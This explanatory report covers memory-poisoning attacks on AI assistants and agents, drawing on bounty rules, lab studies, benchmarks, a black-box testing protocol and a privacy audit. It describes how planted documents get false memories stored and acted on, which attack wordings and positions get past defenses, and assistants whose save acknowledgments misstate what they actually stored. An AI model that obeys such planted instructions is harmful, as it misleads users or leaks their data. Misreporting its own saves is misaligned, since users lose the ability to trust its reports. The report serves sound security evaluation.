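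Microsoft has separate bounty rules for consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The consumer *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", which seems to include changing a model's answers, and up to $30,000 for code injection. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, as well as attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions. The first exclusion doesn't cover a poisoned memory in someone else's account, but Microsoft could decide that the second covers an attack requiring a particular reply. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, for participants in a hacking event.

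| Program | Rules dated | False memory that only biases advice | Memory that leaks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | March 2026 | Unclear | Covered if it works at least half the time |
| Google AI program | October 2025 | Probably covered | Covered |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Probably excluded | Unclear |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | April 2026 | Possibly covered | Probably covered |
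| Microsoft 365 Copilot | February to April 2026 | Dedicated bounty closed | Dedicated bounty closed |

These incentives probably push researchers to combine a memory attack with data theft, as Rehberger did in June 2024, even when the false memory is a serious problem by itself. Outside programs add other incentives. For example, 0DIN offers $2,500 to $7,500 for making certain apps change data without permission, and more for making them run unauthorized commands.

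An assessor should record the bounty rules that applied to each disclosure. Google judged Rehberger's Gemini report under its abuse program, but a similar report after October 2025 would go to a program that covers persistent manipulation. If Gemini disclosures rose after that date, the new rewards could explain the increase even if Gemini's protections had improved.

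## Experiments on reconstructed assistants

A disclosure can show that an attack worked, but a fair comparison also requires a success rate. Researchers can measure that rate on a reconstructed assistant, a copy they build from a model, a system prompt and a memory tool. They can run an attack hundreds of times, change one part of the copy and run it again. But the copy may differ from the product in ways that nobody outside the vendor can check.

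### How the main experiment worked

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka and colleagues, May 2026) used 700 pairs of an ordinary document and a false memory that an attacker might want stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, program code and emails. In 500 pairs, the false memory was a behavior goal, such as a preference for a brand, a political belief or an invented illness. The other 200 had action goals, which would make an agent do something later, such as upload finished files to an outside address.

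The researchers tested six models with two ways of managing memory. In the tool-based setup, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool itself. In the other, a separate model called the external manager reads the conversation afterwards and chooses what to save. The manager receives the user's request and the assistant's reply, but not the document. An attack on this setup therefore succeeds only if the assistant repeats the false claim in its reply and the manager then stores it.

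An automated search produced the tool-based attack. One model proposed wordings to try on a small target model and critiqued the ones that failed. The researchers then tested the 30 best candidates on two older Claude models and used the most effective one on every document. Selecting the attack on Claude models should, if anything, have made it more effective against Claude than against its rivals. The search also used only behavior goals, which may partly explain why action goals were harder to plant.

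Three other models scored the results. The first compared each stored entry with the attacker's goal and counted a success only if the meanings matched. The second rated whether a planted memory influenced later conversations, and its ratings agreed fairly well with 50 human ratings (weighted kappa of 0.73). The third scored agents' actions, and a check of 80 of its decisions found two errors, both of which overstated the attack's success. The third model also counted attempts as successes, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the agent completed every harmful action.

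### What the models stored

The table shows injection rates in percent, with no added defense. The 95% margins of error are about seven points or less.

| Model | Behavior goals, tool | Behavior goals, manager | Action goals, tool | Action goals, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
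| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the least in every column, but distrust of the documents was only part of the reason. Later in the study, the researchers asked each model directly, as a user would, to save false memories of both types. Claude saved 93.0% of the behavior goals but only 56.5% of the action goals. Some of its resistance to action goals therefore came from refusing dangerous content no matter who asked. That refusal is useful protection, but it wouldn't stop a harmless canary value, so we can't use these rates to place Claude on the gating scale.

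When Claude stored nothing, it openly refused in 42% of the behavior cases and 61% of the action cases, often warning the user about the hidden instruction. GPT-5.5 openly refused in at most 2% of either kind, and otherwise mostly just answered the user's question. Both responses keep the entry out of memory, but the user learns not to trust the document only if the assistant gives a warning.

The external manager reduced the rates for every model, but the size of the reduction depends on which model is the manager. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed conversations about 70 documents through five different managers. Across all six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager stored 24.3% of the false memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stored 63.8%. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most permissive of the five, so its manager columns probably overstate the risk for a product with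 a stricter manager.

### Fewer stored memories, but not less harm

The researchers also followed false memories through all three stages. For behavior goals, they took 100 cases in which the user's next conversation touched the memory's topic. Multiplying the injection, retrieval and usage rates gives:

GPT-5.4: 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0%

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 72.0% × 87.5% × 82.5% = 52.0%

GPT-5.4 stored 94 of the 100 false memories. The system retrieved 90 of those, and 41 influenced the answers. Claude stored 72, of which the system retrieved 63, and 52 influenced the answers. Claude did worse despite storing fewer false memories because it relied on them more. In a separate test with planted memories, invented personal details such as an illness influenced Claude in 51% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 28%. A model that personalizes its answers well may also be more easily misled by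 a false memory.

The 11-point difference is weak evidence that Claude is worse overall. With 100 cases per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The result also depends on how strong an influence must be to count. In the separate usage test, the scoring model rated the influence as strong in 32 of GPT-5.4's 42 influenced conversations and 45 of Claude's 71. If the same proportions held here, strong influence would occur in about 31% of GPT-5.4's cases and 33% of Claude's. The calculation does show that a large advantage in storage can disappear by the time the memory is used.

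| Model | Behavior goals, end to end | Action goals, end to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 66.0% |

For action goals, the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude reverses, and this time the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Claude stored only three of the 100 action goals, though it acted on all three. People who use an assistant mainly for advice and people who let it handle files could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results.

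These figures are for related requests. When the next request was unrelated, end-to-end success was at most 1% for behavior goals and 5% for action goals, because the model that selected memories usually left out the planted one. A simpler, common method ranks memories by how close their meaning is to the request and always returns a fixed number. That method retrieved planted action goals at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that using it would raise end-to-end success for unrelated tasks to as much as 27.5%. Vendors could therefore reduce the harm considerably by changing how the assistant selects memories, without changing what it stores.

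### Swapping the setup

In the results so far, each model ran in a setup based on its vendor's product. To separate the effects of model and setup, the researchers ran three models in all three vendor-style setups. They swapped the whole setup each time: the system prompt, the memory tool, the place where old memories appear and the format in which documents reach the model. They tested each combination against 50 behavior goals and 50 action goals. The table gives the injection rate across all 100 goals, with the rates for behavior and action goals in parentheses.

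| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% (100%, 94%) | 3% (4%, 2%) | 1% (2%, 0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% (98%, 56%) | 36% (66%, 6%) | 9% (18%, 0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% (96%, 100%) | 46% (68%, 24%) | 80% (86%, 74%) |

The poisoning rate for GPT-5.5 was 97% in the GPT-style setup and 3% in the Claude-style one, so it would be wrong to call the model easy to poison without naming the setup.

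Claude's advantage over Gemini also depends on the setup. The gap is 44 points when each model uses its own vendor's setup (36% for Claude and 80% for Gemini). When both models use the same setup, the gap is 10 points in the Claude-style setup, 21 in the GPT-style setup (77% and 98%), and 71 in the Gemini-style setup. Because the two models respond so differently to the same setup, no fixed share of Claude's advantage can be attributed to the model or to Anthropic's setup.

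An assessor should therefore credit the combination of model and setup that the vendor ships, rather than either one alone. Gemini stored 46% of the false memories in the Claude-style setup, and Claude's model stored 98% of the behavior goals in the GPT-style setup. Claude's model resisted action goals somewhat better there, storing 56% of them, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini.

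The researchers swapped everything at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part of a setup helped. The document format may have mattered, because the GPT-style setup inserts a document as unlabeled plain text, which could make a stranger's words look more like the user's. The attack may also have worked better in the GPT-style setup because it refers to memory by the same name as ChatGPT's memory tool.

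GPT-5.5 may also have made less use of unfamiliar memory tools in general. If so, its rates of 1% and 3% would partly reflect a memory that didn't work. The researchers don't report whether legitimate requests still worked in the swapped setups, which would have settled this.

### How the wording of an attack changes the ranking

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an attack from earlier research that disguises the false memory as a user's review. In the tool-based arrangement, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of the behavior goals in this form, Gemini 62.4% and Claude none. A tester using only this attack would have ranked GPT-5.5 close to Claude and far ahead of Gemini, but GPT-5.5 came last of the three against the attack from the automated search.

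To find out which features mattered, the researchers tried 20 versions of the attack on 30 cases each. The phrasing of the request mattered far more than the formatting around it, which changed each model's average by less than five points. GPT-5.4 obeyed 97.5% of direct requests to save and 72.5% of conversational ones, but only 2.5% of very brief ones and 8.3% of indirect remarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 24.2% for any style of phrasing.

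When a test uses a single wording, a low injection rate is weak evidence of good protection, but a high rate is much stronger evidence of weakness, since an attacker needs only one wording that works. Comparisons should use several wordings and report both the average rate and the rate for the most successful wording for each product.

### Defenses against an attacker who adapts

The study includes four defenses that work by changing the text the model reads:

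- **Plain instruction:** the rule described earlier against saving outside content without the user's confirmation.
- **Optimized instruction:** an automated search rewrites that instruction repeatedly, learning from attacks that got through and from legitimate requests that the model wrongly blocked.
- **Marked document:** labels around the document identify it as untrusted, and a reminder follows it.
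- **Plain instruction and marked document:** the assistant uses both together.

The researchers then searched for a new attack with a defense in place. Each cell in the table shows the injection rate for the original attack, followed by the rate for the adapted one. All figures are percentages for behavior goals in the tool-based arrangement.

| Model | Plain instruction | Optimized instruction | Marked document | Instruction and marks |
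|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

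The same sentence in a system prompt can stop every attack on one model and almost none on another. The plain instruction cut the attack success rate from 88.6% to zero on Gemini, but only from 99.4% to 96.8% on GPT-5.4. Such an instruction in a leaked system prompt is therefore weak evidence of a product's protection until someone tests it with that product's model.

The optimized instruction worked very well against the original attack but much less well against the adapted one, which raised the attack success rate on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%. The adapted attack's results aren't a worst case, because it was sometimes less effective than the original. The researchers also describe the adapted attack as tuned for marked documents, so an attack tuned against the optimized instruction might succeed more often.

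The attack's position in the document also matters. With marked documents, attacks at the end planted 3% of behavior goals in Kimi K2.6, while the same attacks in the middle planted 58%. GPT-5.5 stayed at 8% or below in every position. A tester who attacked only at the end would have rated the defense nearly perfect on both models.

Scanning documents before the assistant reads them gave better results. The best scanner, based on the model Gemma-4-26B, caught at least 99.9% of the planted instructions and raised no false alarms on harmless documents. However, the test used only 20 attack templates, many of which contained recognizable commands, and the researchers report no attempt to adapt them to the scanner. The filters that Dash and colleagues tested did much worse on false memories that read like ordinary facts. After retraining on memory attacks, one filter improved from catching 38%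 of attacks to 48%, but the most accurate one fell from 68% to 62%.

### Whether legitimate saves still worked

A defense that stops the assistant from saving anything would also score zero in the table above. To check for this, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something, once with the plain instruction and once with the optimized one. The models saved something in 839 of the 840 trials, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1% of them. Gemini had the lowest match rate, 87.1% with the plain instruction, mostly because it shortened entries and left out details.

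This rules out the worst possibility, that the two instructions switched memory off. It can't show whether the instructions made memory slightly worse, because the researchers report no results for the same requests without a defense.

None of the 70 requests came with a document either, so they match only the easiest of the three situations described earlier. The test leaves the harder ones, such as the hotel email, unexamined. It also couldn't cover the defense of marking documents, so the near-zero rates for that defense on Claude and Gemini have no matching evidence that the assistants still saved useful information.

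### One model in two agents

The gap between OpenClaw and HERMES described earlier comes from MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues. It has 3,240 test cases covering six types of attack and seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and running code. After each task, a scoring model searched the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction. If the instruction was there, the agent got a related request in a new session, and the scoring model checked whether the instruction had affected the response.

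OpenClaw and HERMES are agents that developers can install and modify, not consumer assistants. The table shows the share of attacks that each agent stored and the share that later changed its behavior.

| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, end to end | HERMES, stored | HERMES, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common reply | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
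| Claim repeated to survive a summary | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Useful-looking fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

HERMES did worse than OpenClaw on every attack, but the gap varied widely. Plain commands succeeded end to end about four and a half times as often on HERMES, and useful-looking facts about 55 times as often. A benchmark can therefore make two products look fairly similar or very different, depending on how many attacks of each type it includes.

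The results for useful-looking facts also limit what can be concluded from the wording experiment. GPT-5.4 rarely saved anything in response to an indirect remark, but HERMES stored nearly two-thirds of the planted facts, which contained no command. If a commercial assistant has a background process that saves as freely, a test using only direct requests could miss its main weakness.

MPBench used only one model, and the gap between the agents might be narrower or wider with another. For email, Slack and web pages, it gave the agent the attacker's text directly, labeled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. Real deployments may not label such text, so the measured rates could be too low.

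### Memory systems over many tasks

Most of these experiments end after one later conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows false memories for longer, using 155 series of 3 to 60 tasks, such as managing a calendar, planning a trip or paying a bill. It compares five open-source memory systems that developers can attach to an agent: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. The attacker's text appears once, in the output of one of the agent's tools. The attacker does nothing after that, so the text can affect later tasks only through memory.

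The following results come from the 93 series that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and a separate attack tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Series in which it stored the attack | Later tasks in which it retrieved the attack | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
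| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti had the worst storage result, since it stored the attack every time, but it also had the fewest affected tasks. It keeps a full record of each session but retrieves only short facts extracted from that record, and these often leave out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 extracts facts when it writes to memory, which may explain why it sometimes failed to store the attack.

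Which system did worst depends on the measure. Letta had the most affected tasks, but A-MEM had the most series with at least one affected task. The number of affected tasks is probably the better measure of harm when the instruction is to recommend a particular hotel, but a single success may do enough harm when the instruction is to transfer money.

Stored attacks also multiplied, because when an agent followed the planted instruction, the record of that task could become a new memory containing the same instruction. With A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that retrieved the attack also retrieved at least one entry written or altered after the original. Deleting the original would have left those later entries in place.

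Yang and colleagues also tested the memory systems with about 48 ordinary conversations loaded into memory before the tasks began. In mixed series of tasks without this history, Letta was affected in around 15% of later tasks, even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. With the history, none of Letta's later tasks were affected, but Memora was still affected at least once in 45% of the series. A tester who uses only new accounts could rank products differently from one who uses accounts with months of conversations, so it would be worth testing both.

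The benchmark also provides some evidence on newer models, but its setups, attacks and tasks all differ from those in *Hidden in Memory*, so it isn't a repeat of that study. The researchers ran the same attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, GLM-5.3-Flash and the older GPT-5.4-mini. Newer models weren't consistently safer. With Letta, the attack affected 5% of later tasks on GPT-5.4-mini and 46% on GPT-5.6-Luna. With Memora, it affected 49% on GPT-5.4-mini and 30% on GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers had tuned the attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna, which may make the other three models look safer than they are. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with all four models.

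### How closely the copies match the products

Pulipaka and colleagues based their vendor-style setups mainly on system prompts that people had extracted and posted online. They checked these prompts against other copies and, for Claude, against Anthropic's published notes. To save money, they cut Claude's prompt to about a tenth of its length, keeping the parts about memory. The attack succeeded in 32 of 50 cases with the full prompt and 31 of 50 with the short one. The similar results are reassuring, but 50 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference. To learn how documents reach each model, they uploaded test files and asked the assistants to describe what they saw. The descriptions agreed across two sessions per vendor, but they are the models' own reports and may be inaccurate.

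The Gemini results are the hardest to apply to a product. The extracted prompts contained no tool for writing memories, so the researchers supplied their own simple one. The 88.6% rate therefore comes from Google's model using a memory tool that Google didn't design. Kimi and DeepSeek used a generic setup derived from ChatGPT's prompt, so their results apply to the models and not to any company's assistant.

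The copies also lack any filters that run on the vendors' servers, which could make them easier to poison than the real products. The researchers partly addressed this by testing some of their successful attacks on live websites. But a copy can also be harder to poison than the product if it leaves out a way of writing to memory. These copies save memories during or just after one conversation, and none reads across many chats in the background the way ChatGPT's dreaming does.

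OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the study. OpenAI also began replacing ChatGPT's memory system the month after the paper appeared, so the GPT-style results apply to a system that many users no longer have.

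## Tests on live products

In a black-box test, the tester uses the real website or app and observes only what goes in and what comes out. The test therefore includes whatever the vendor runs on its own servers, which a laboratory copy leaves out. But the vendor controls the model, the filters and the number of messages allowed per day. When a planted memory fails to appear, the tester usually can't tell why.

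### A protocol for testing from outside

The procedure below works for any product with memory and supplies most of the observations that the earlier scales require.

1. Open new accounts in sets of three, on the same plan and in the same region. In the first account, the assistant will read a document containing a planted claim. In the second, the benign control, it will read the same document without the claim. In the third, the user will directly ask it to remember the claim.
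2. Record the product, plan, surface, region, model, app version, date and every memory setting, with screenshots.
3. Invent a canary value for each claim, and cover several kinds of fact, such as a preference, a work detail, a health condition and an account number.
4. Give the assistant the document with an ordinary task, continue the conversation, and note whether it announces a save.
5. Copy the visible list of memories before asking any questions.
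6. Ask what the assistant remembers, set a task that needs the fact, and then ask about the fact directly without revealing its value. Use a new session each time.
7. Delete the entry, then the related chats and files.
8. Repeat steps 5 and 6 after 48 hours and again just after the vendor's stated deletion period.
9. Have someone who doesn't know which account is which score the answers.

The two extra accounts help testers avoid opposite mistakes. An assistant asked to suggest a drink may name Brand X without any planted memory, and the benign control shows how often that happens. If the brand comes up in 30% of conversations in the first account and 10% in the control, the planted claim explains about 20 percentage points. The third account shows whether memory works. If the assistant can't remember a fact when the user asks it to, its failure to store the planted one isn't evidence that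 its protections work.

Canary values need to be hard to guess. If a fact has *k* equally likely values, an assistant that knows nothing will guess right one time in *k*, or half the time for a yes-or-no fact. For their audit, FORGETMENOT, Jarin and colleagues prompted a model for rare but plausible values. For each identity number, they generated 100 candidates and picked from those that were least predictable according to GPT-2, an old and small language model.

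Test results also depend on the kind of fact tested. In the same audit, Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers, that users mentioned in passing, but it stored every financial fact. A tester who planted only a phone number or only a salary would therefore misjudge how much Claude remembers.

The order of the steps matters because a question can create the memory it is meant to detect. If the tester asks, "Do you remember that my meeting room is called Tarrow?", the name is then in a chat that the assistant can search later. A neutral question can cause the same problem if the assistant answers it correctly, because the chat then contains the answer. The safest solution is to use a separate set of accounts for each type of question. Asking the least revealing question first is less safe but requires fewer accounts.

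Direct questions alone can miss saved facts that tasks reveal. Across the five products in the audit, tasks and direct questions recovered saved facts about equally often (24.5% and 23.8% of the time), but not always the same ones. According to 9to5Google, a tester can also ask Gemini whether an answer used past chats, though the reply is only a clue because it comes from the model.

Some trials should include no request to remember anything, because assistants save most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which used data donated by ChatGPT users, found that 96% of memory entries were made without a direct command. It identified commands by their wording, so it may have missed some that were phrased unusually. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates and found that 95.36% were automatic.

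Audits of other systems offer useful methods. *Big Help or Big Brother* (2025), an audit of AI browser assistants, lists the version of each assistant it tested. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) generates its invented users at random, giving each an age, an education, one of nine political types and a US city, with larger cities more likely to be chosen. Generating users this way makes results depend less on any one invented person.

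### An audit of five products

For FORGETMENOT, Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in about 3,800 sessions during June and July 2026. They invented two users and gave each 83 attributes in 11 categories, from a favorite food to a criminal record. A researcher logged in to each account by hand, and a program then operated the website.

The assistants learned these facts in two ways. In the plain version, the user mentioned them while getting help with something else, such as an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the cued version, the user pasted a text that contained the facts along with phrases such as "remember", and in the next message asked for a task such as a summary.

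The researchers questioned each assistant in three states: with all memory available, with the chats deleted but saved memory kept, and with both deleted. The next table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that appeared in the second state, first for the plain version and then for the cued one. "Any check" combines the visible list, a general question about what the assistant remembers, and direct questions about each attribute.

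| Product | Visible list | Direct questions | Any check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 / 45.8 | 71.1 / 80.7 | 80.7 / 84.3 |
| Gemini | 0 / 0 | 30.1 / 42.2 | 33.7 / 44.6 |
| Copilot | 0 / 39.8 | 34.9 / 57.8 | 39.8 / 65.1 |
| Claude | 25.3 / 34.9 | 25.3 / 38.6 | 31.3 / 47.0 |

Storage increased with cues in Copilot, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. In Replika it fell from about 59% to 47%, judging by the averages for all five products. Copilot's increase was the largest, at 21 attributes, or 25 percentage points. A rough calculation that treats the attributes as independent puts the 95% margin of error on these increases at 12 to 15 points. Copilot's increase is well outside that margin and Claude's 16-point increase is barely outside it, while those of Gemini and ChatGPT could be due to chance. The true margins may be wider, because users revealed related attributes in the same conversation.

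These figures also depend on counting an attribute as stored if it turned up even once. The share of individual answers that revealed the fact gives a different picture:

| Product | Plain | Cued | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 45.5% | 10.5 |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 21.4% | 11.1 |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| Claude | 10.1% | 19.4% | 9.4 |

Copilot now has the smallest increase, and all four are close together. Counting anything that ever turns up makes sense for privacy, since revealing a secret once may be enough to cause harm. For poisoning, the share of answers is probably more useful, because a false memory has to come back in the conversation where it would cause harm.

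The cues may not explain the whole increase, because the cued conversations used different texts and ran for only four or five turns, compared with 10 to 14 for the plain ones. The researchers also ran a smaller comparison with 12 attributes, in which users also explicitly asked the assistants to remember information. Most of the assistants stored more from pasted text with cues than from those requests, which suggests that they don't reliably distinguish a user's request from a phrase in pasted text.

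The small comparison also varied whether the task came in the same message as the pasted text. Copilot stored 11 of the 12 attributes when the task came in a separate message and eight when it came in the same one. If this made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time. The researchers used separate messages in the main audit, partly because that version led to the most stored attributes, so the cued results may be somewhat higher than with other ways of pasting text.

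### Saves the assistant announced

Jarin and colleagues measured whether the assistant agreed to save the pasted facts, and the results differ a great deal from what they later recovered. A quick test might check only whether the assistant agrees.

| Product | Saves acknowledged | Attributes found later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.4% | 84.3% |
| Gemini | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| Copilot | 75.6% | 65.1% |
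| Claude | 21.2% | 47.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% | about 47% |

Claude and Gemini are about equal in what the researchers later found stored, with Gemini slightly lower. Yet Claude looks far more cautious by acknowledgments, where its rate is 61 points below Gemini's. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, since the first counts attempts and the second counts attributes that turned up at least once. Even so, a tester who relied on acknowledgments would badly underestimate how much Claude stored and overestimate how much Gemini did.

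A background write could explain Claude's result, though the audit can't confirm this. The assistant may decline to save information during the conversation, while a separate process later summarizes the conversation and saves the information anyway.

Gemini's low figure has at least two possible explanations. It may have said it saved facts that it never stored, or it may have stored them and then declined to reveal them. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its answers to the indirect questions, compared with 2.5% for Replika. An assistant that tends to avoid discussing personal details will appear to remember less than it does, which is another reason to use harmless canary values.

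### What the visible list misses

With cued text, direct questions to ChatGPT recovered 35 percentage points more of the attributes than appeared in its list. The gap was 42 points for Gemini, 18 for Copilot and 4 for Claude. Without cues, Claude's list and its answers each contained 25.3% of the attributes, but not all the same ones, since combining all the checks brought the total to 31.3%. None of the four would reach the top level of the visibility scale, which requires that nothing outside the list affects the answers.

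Copilot's list was empty after the plain conversations but held 39.8% of the attributes after the cued ones. It seems that phrases such as "remember" made Copilot create entries that users could see, while facts mentioned in passing were stored where users couldn't see them. If planted claims work the same way, an attack that doesn't tell the assistant to remember anything may be harder to detect, even if it succeeds less often.

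Some of this hidden memory may have been old chats. The researchers deleted the chats before measuring, but a vendor may need time to remove them from everything the assistant can search. Users could encounter the facts either way, but a tester who wants to know which store holds a false memory would need to wait longer after deleting the chats before checking.

### Deletion and the 48-hour wait

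In the final stage, Jarin and colleagues deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the percentage of answers to direct questions that revealed the fact, before and after this last deletion. The "before" figures for Replika are estimates from the averages.

| Product | Plain, before → after | Cued, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 → 26.7 | 45.5 → 28.3 |
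| Gemini | 10.3 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 7.9 |
| Copilot | 24.8 → 23.8 | 33.3 → 1.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 → 0.6 | 19.4 → 5.0 |
| Replika | about 26 → 13.4 | about 21 → 17.8 |

Deletion worked well for Claude and poorly for ChatGPT. For Copilot, it made almost no difference after the plain conversations but removed nearly everything after the cued ones. This may be because the button for deleting all memories removes only what is on the visible list, which was empty in the plain case. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the cued facts weren't on the list either, and most of those also stopped turning up.

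The Gemini result doesn't test full deletion. Google documented an option to delete all memories, but it wasn't available, so the researchers repeated the steps for deleting chats. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also removes its related activity and anything created in it, such as documents, which may be why so little came back.

Whether 48 hours is long enough depends on the vendor. OpenAI says that deleted chats disappear from view immediately and that it permanently deletes them within 30 days, with some exceptions. It warns on its memory page that deletion and memory updates can take time to propagate. ChatGPT's 26.7% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its stated deadline, though it does mean that someone who deleted everything on Monday could still see deleted information come up on Wednesday. A vendor could prevent that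 by blocking the assistant's access immediately and erasing the stored copies later.

A retest on day 31 would show whether ChatGPT's deletion was slow or had failed. Microsoft's stated seven-day period applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a tester shouldn't assume that the consumer version follows it. If a vendor doesn't state a period, the tester has to choose one, use it for every product without a stated period, and report it.

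The audit also doesn't describe a control account that never received the facts, so some of the apparent leaks could be lucky guesses. However, after deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned a history of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa, which an assistant is unlikely to guess. Gemini's rate of zero after the plain conversations also suggests that its lucky guesses were rare. But if a product guesses more freely and the attribute is yes-or-no, a leak rate of a few percent after deletion could be chance.

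### Why this is weak evidence about attackers

FORGETMENOT is mainly a privacy audit, and its strongest evidence concerns visibility and deletion. It provides less evidence about whether a stranger can plant a false memory.

The pasted facts were true and described the account holder. Saving a note that someone pastes in about their own medical history may be intrusive, but it doesn't add anything false to the assistant's memory. The audit didn't test whether an assistant would save a stranger's false claim about the user, or one that contradicted what it had already stored.

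The text was also pasted into the user's own message, which bypasses any protections a product might apply to web pages, emails and uploaded files, such as labeling them as untrusted or blocking writes while they are open. Attackers can exploit this by persuading people to copy and paste something, but Copilot's 65.1% doesn't measure its injection rate from a web page.

The audit used only free accounts with default settings, so the results may not apply to paid plans with other memory features. This probably matters less for Gemini than it once would have, because its recall of past chats began reaching free accounts months before the audit.

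Jarin and colleagues describe their attack techniques as fairly basic and caution against treating the results as upper limits. A finding of high storage is therefore more informative than one of low storage, as in the laboratory tests of wording.

The email test covered only Gemini, because the other four assistants wouldn't complete such tasks on their own. Gemini revealed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside address at least once. Those four may lack the capability rather than have a better defense, and they will need the same test if their vendors add it.

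### Laboratory attacks repeated on real websites

Pulipaka and colleagues manually tried 25 documents on each of four websites. These trials come closer to the attack that matters here, because a stranger's document planted a false memory in a real product.

| Product | Behavior goals stored | Action goals stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 25 |
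| Kimi (K2.6) | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro) | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 25 |

The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so these figures aren't success rates for attacks on the products in general. They wanted to know whether their copies of the products were realistic. If the copies were perfect, nearly all of these attacks should also work on the websites.

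Claude's results show how misleading the totals could be. Claude stored all six action goals on the website, but only 6.5% of the attacks with such goals had worked in the laboratory. If those six were typical of the attacks that worked, around 6.5% of all action attacks would work in both places. The same reasoning for behavior goals gives about 61%, which is the laboratory rate of 64.2% multiplied by 18/19. The true website rates could be higher, since some attacks that failed in the laboratory might work on the website. Because the estimates for action and behavior goals differ so much, Claude's total isn't comparable with the others. Its sample contained 19 behavior goals and six action goals, while the others had 13 and 12.

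The trials help show whether the copies exaggerated the danger by leaving out the vendors' own filters. Any filters ChatGPT and Claude had at the time stopped at most one of the 25 attacks on each product.

Gemini's result is harder to interpret. In several trials it said it couldn't form memories, although the memory setting was on. In others it said it had saved a memory, but the researchers couldn't find the entry. They attribute Gemini's lower total mainly to this inconsistency.

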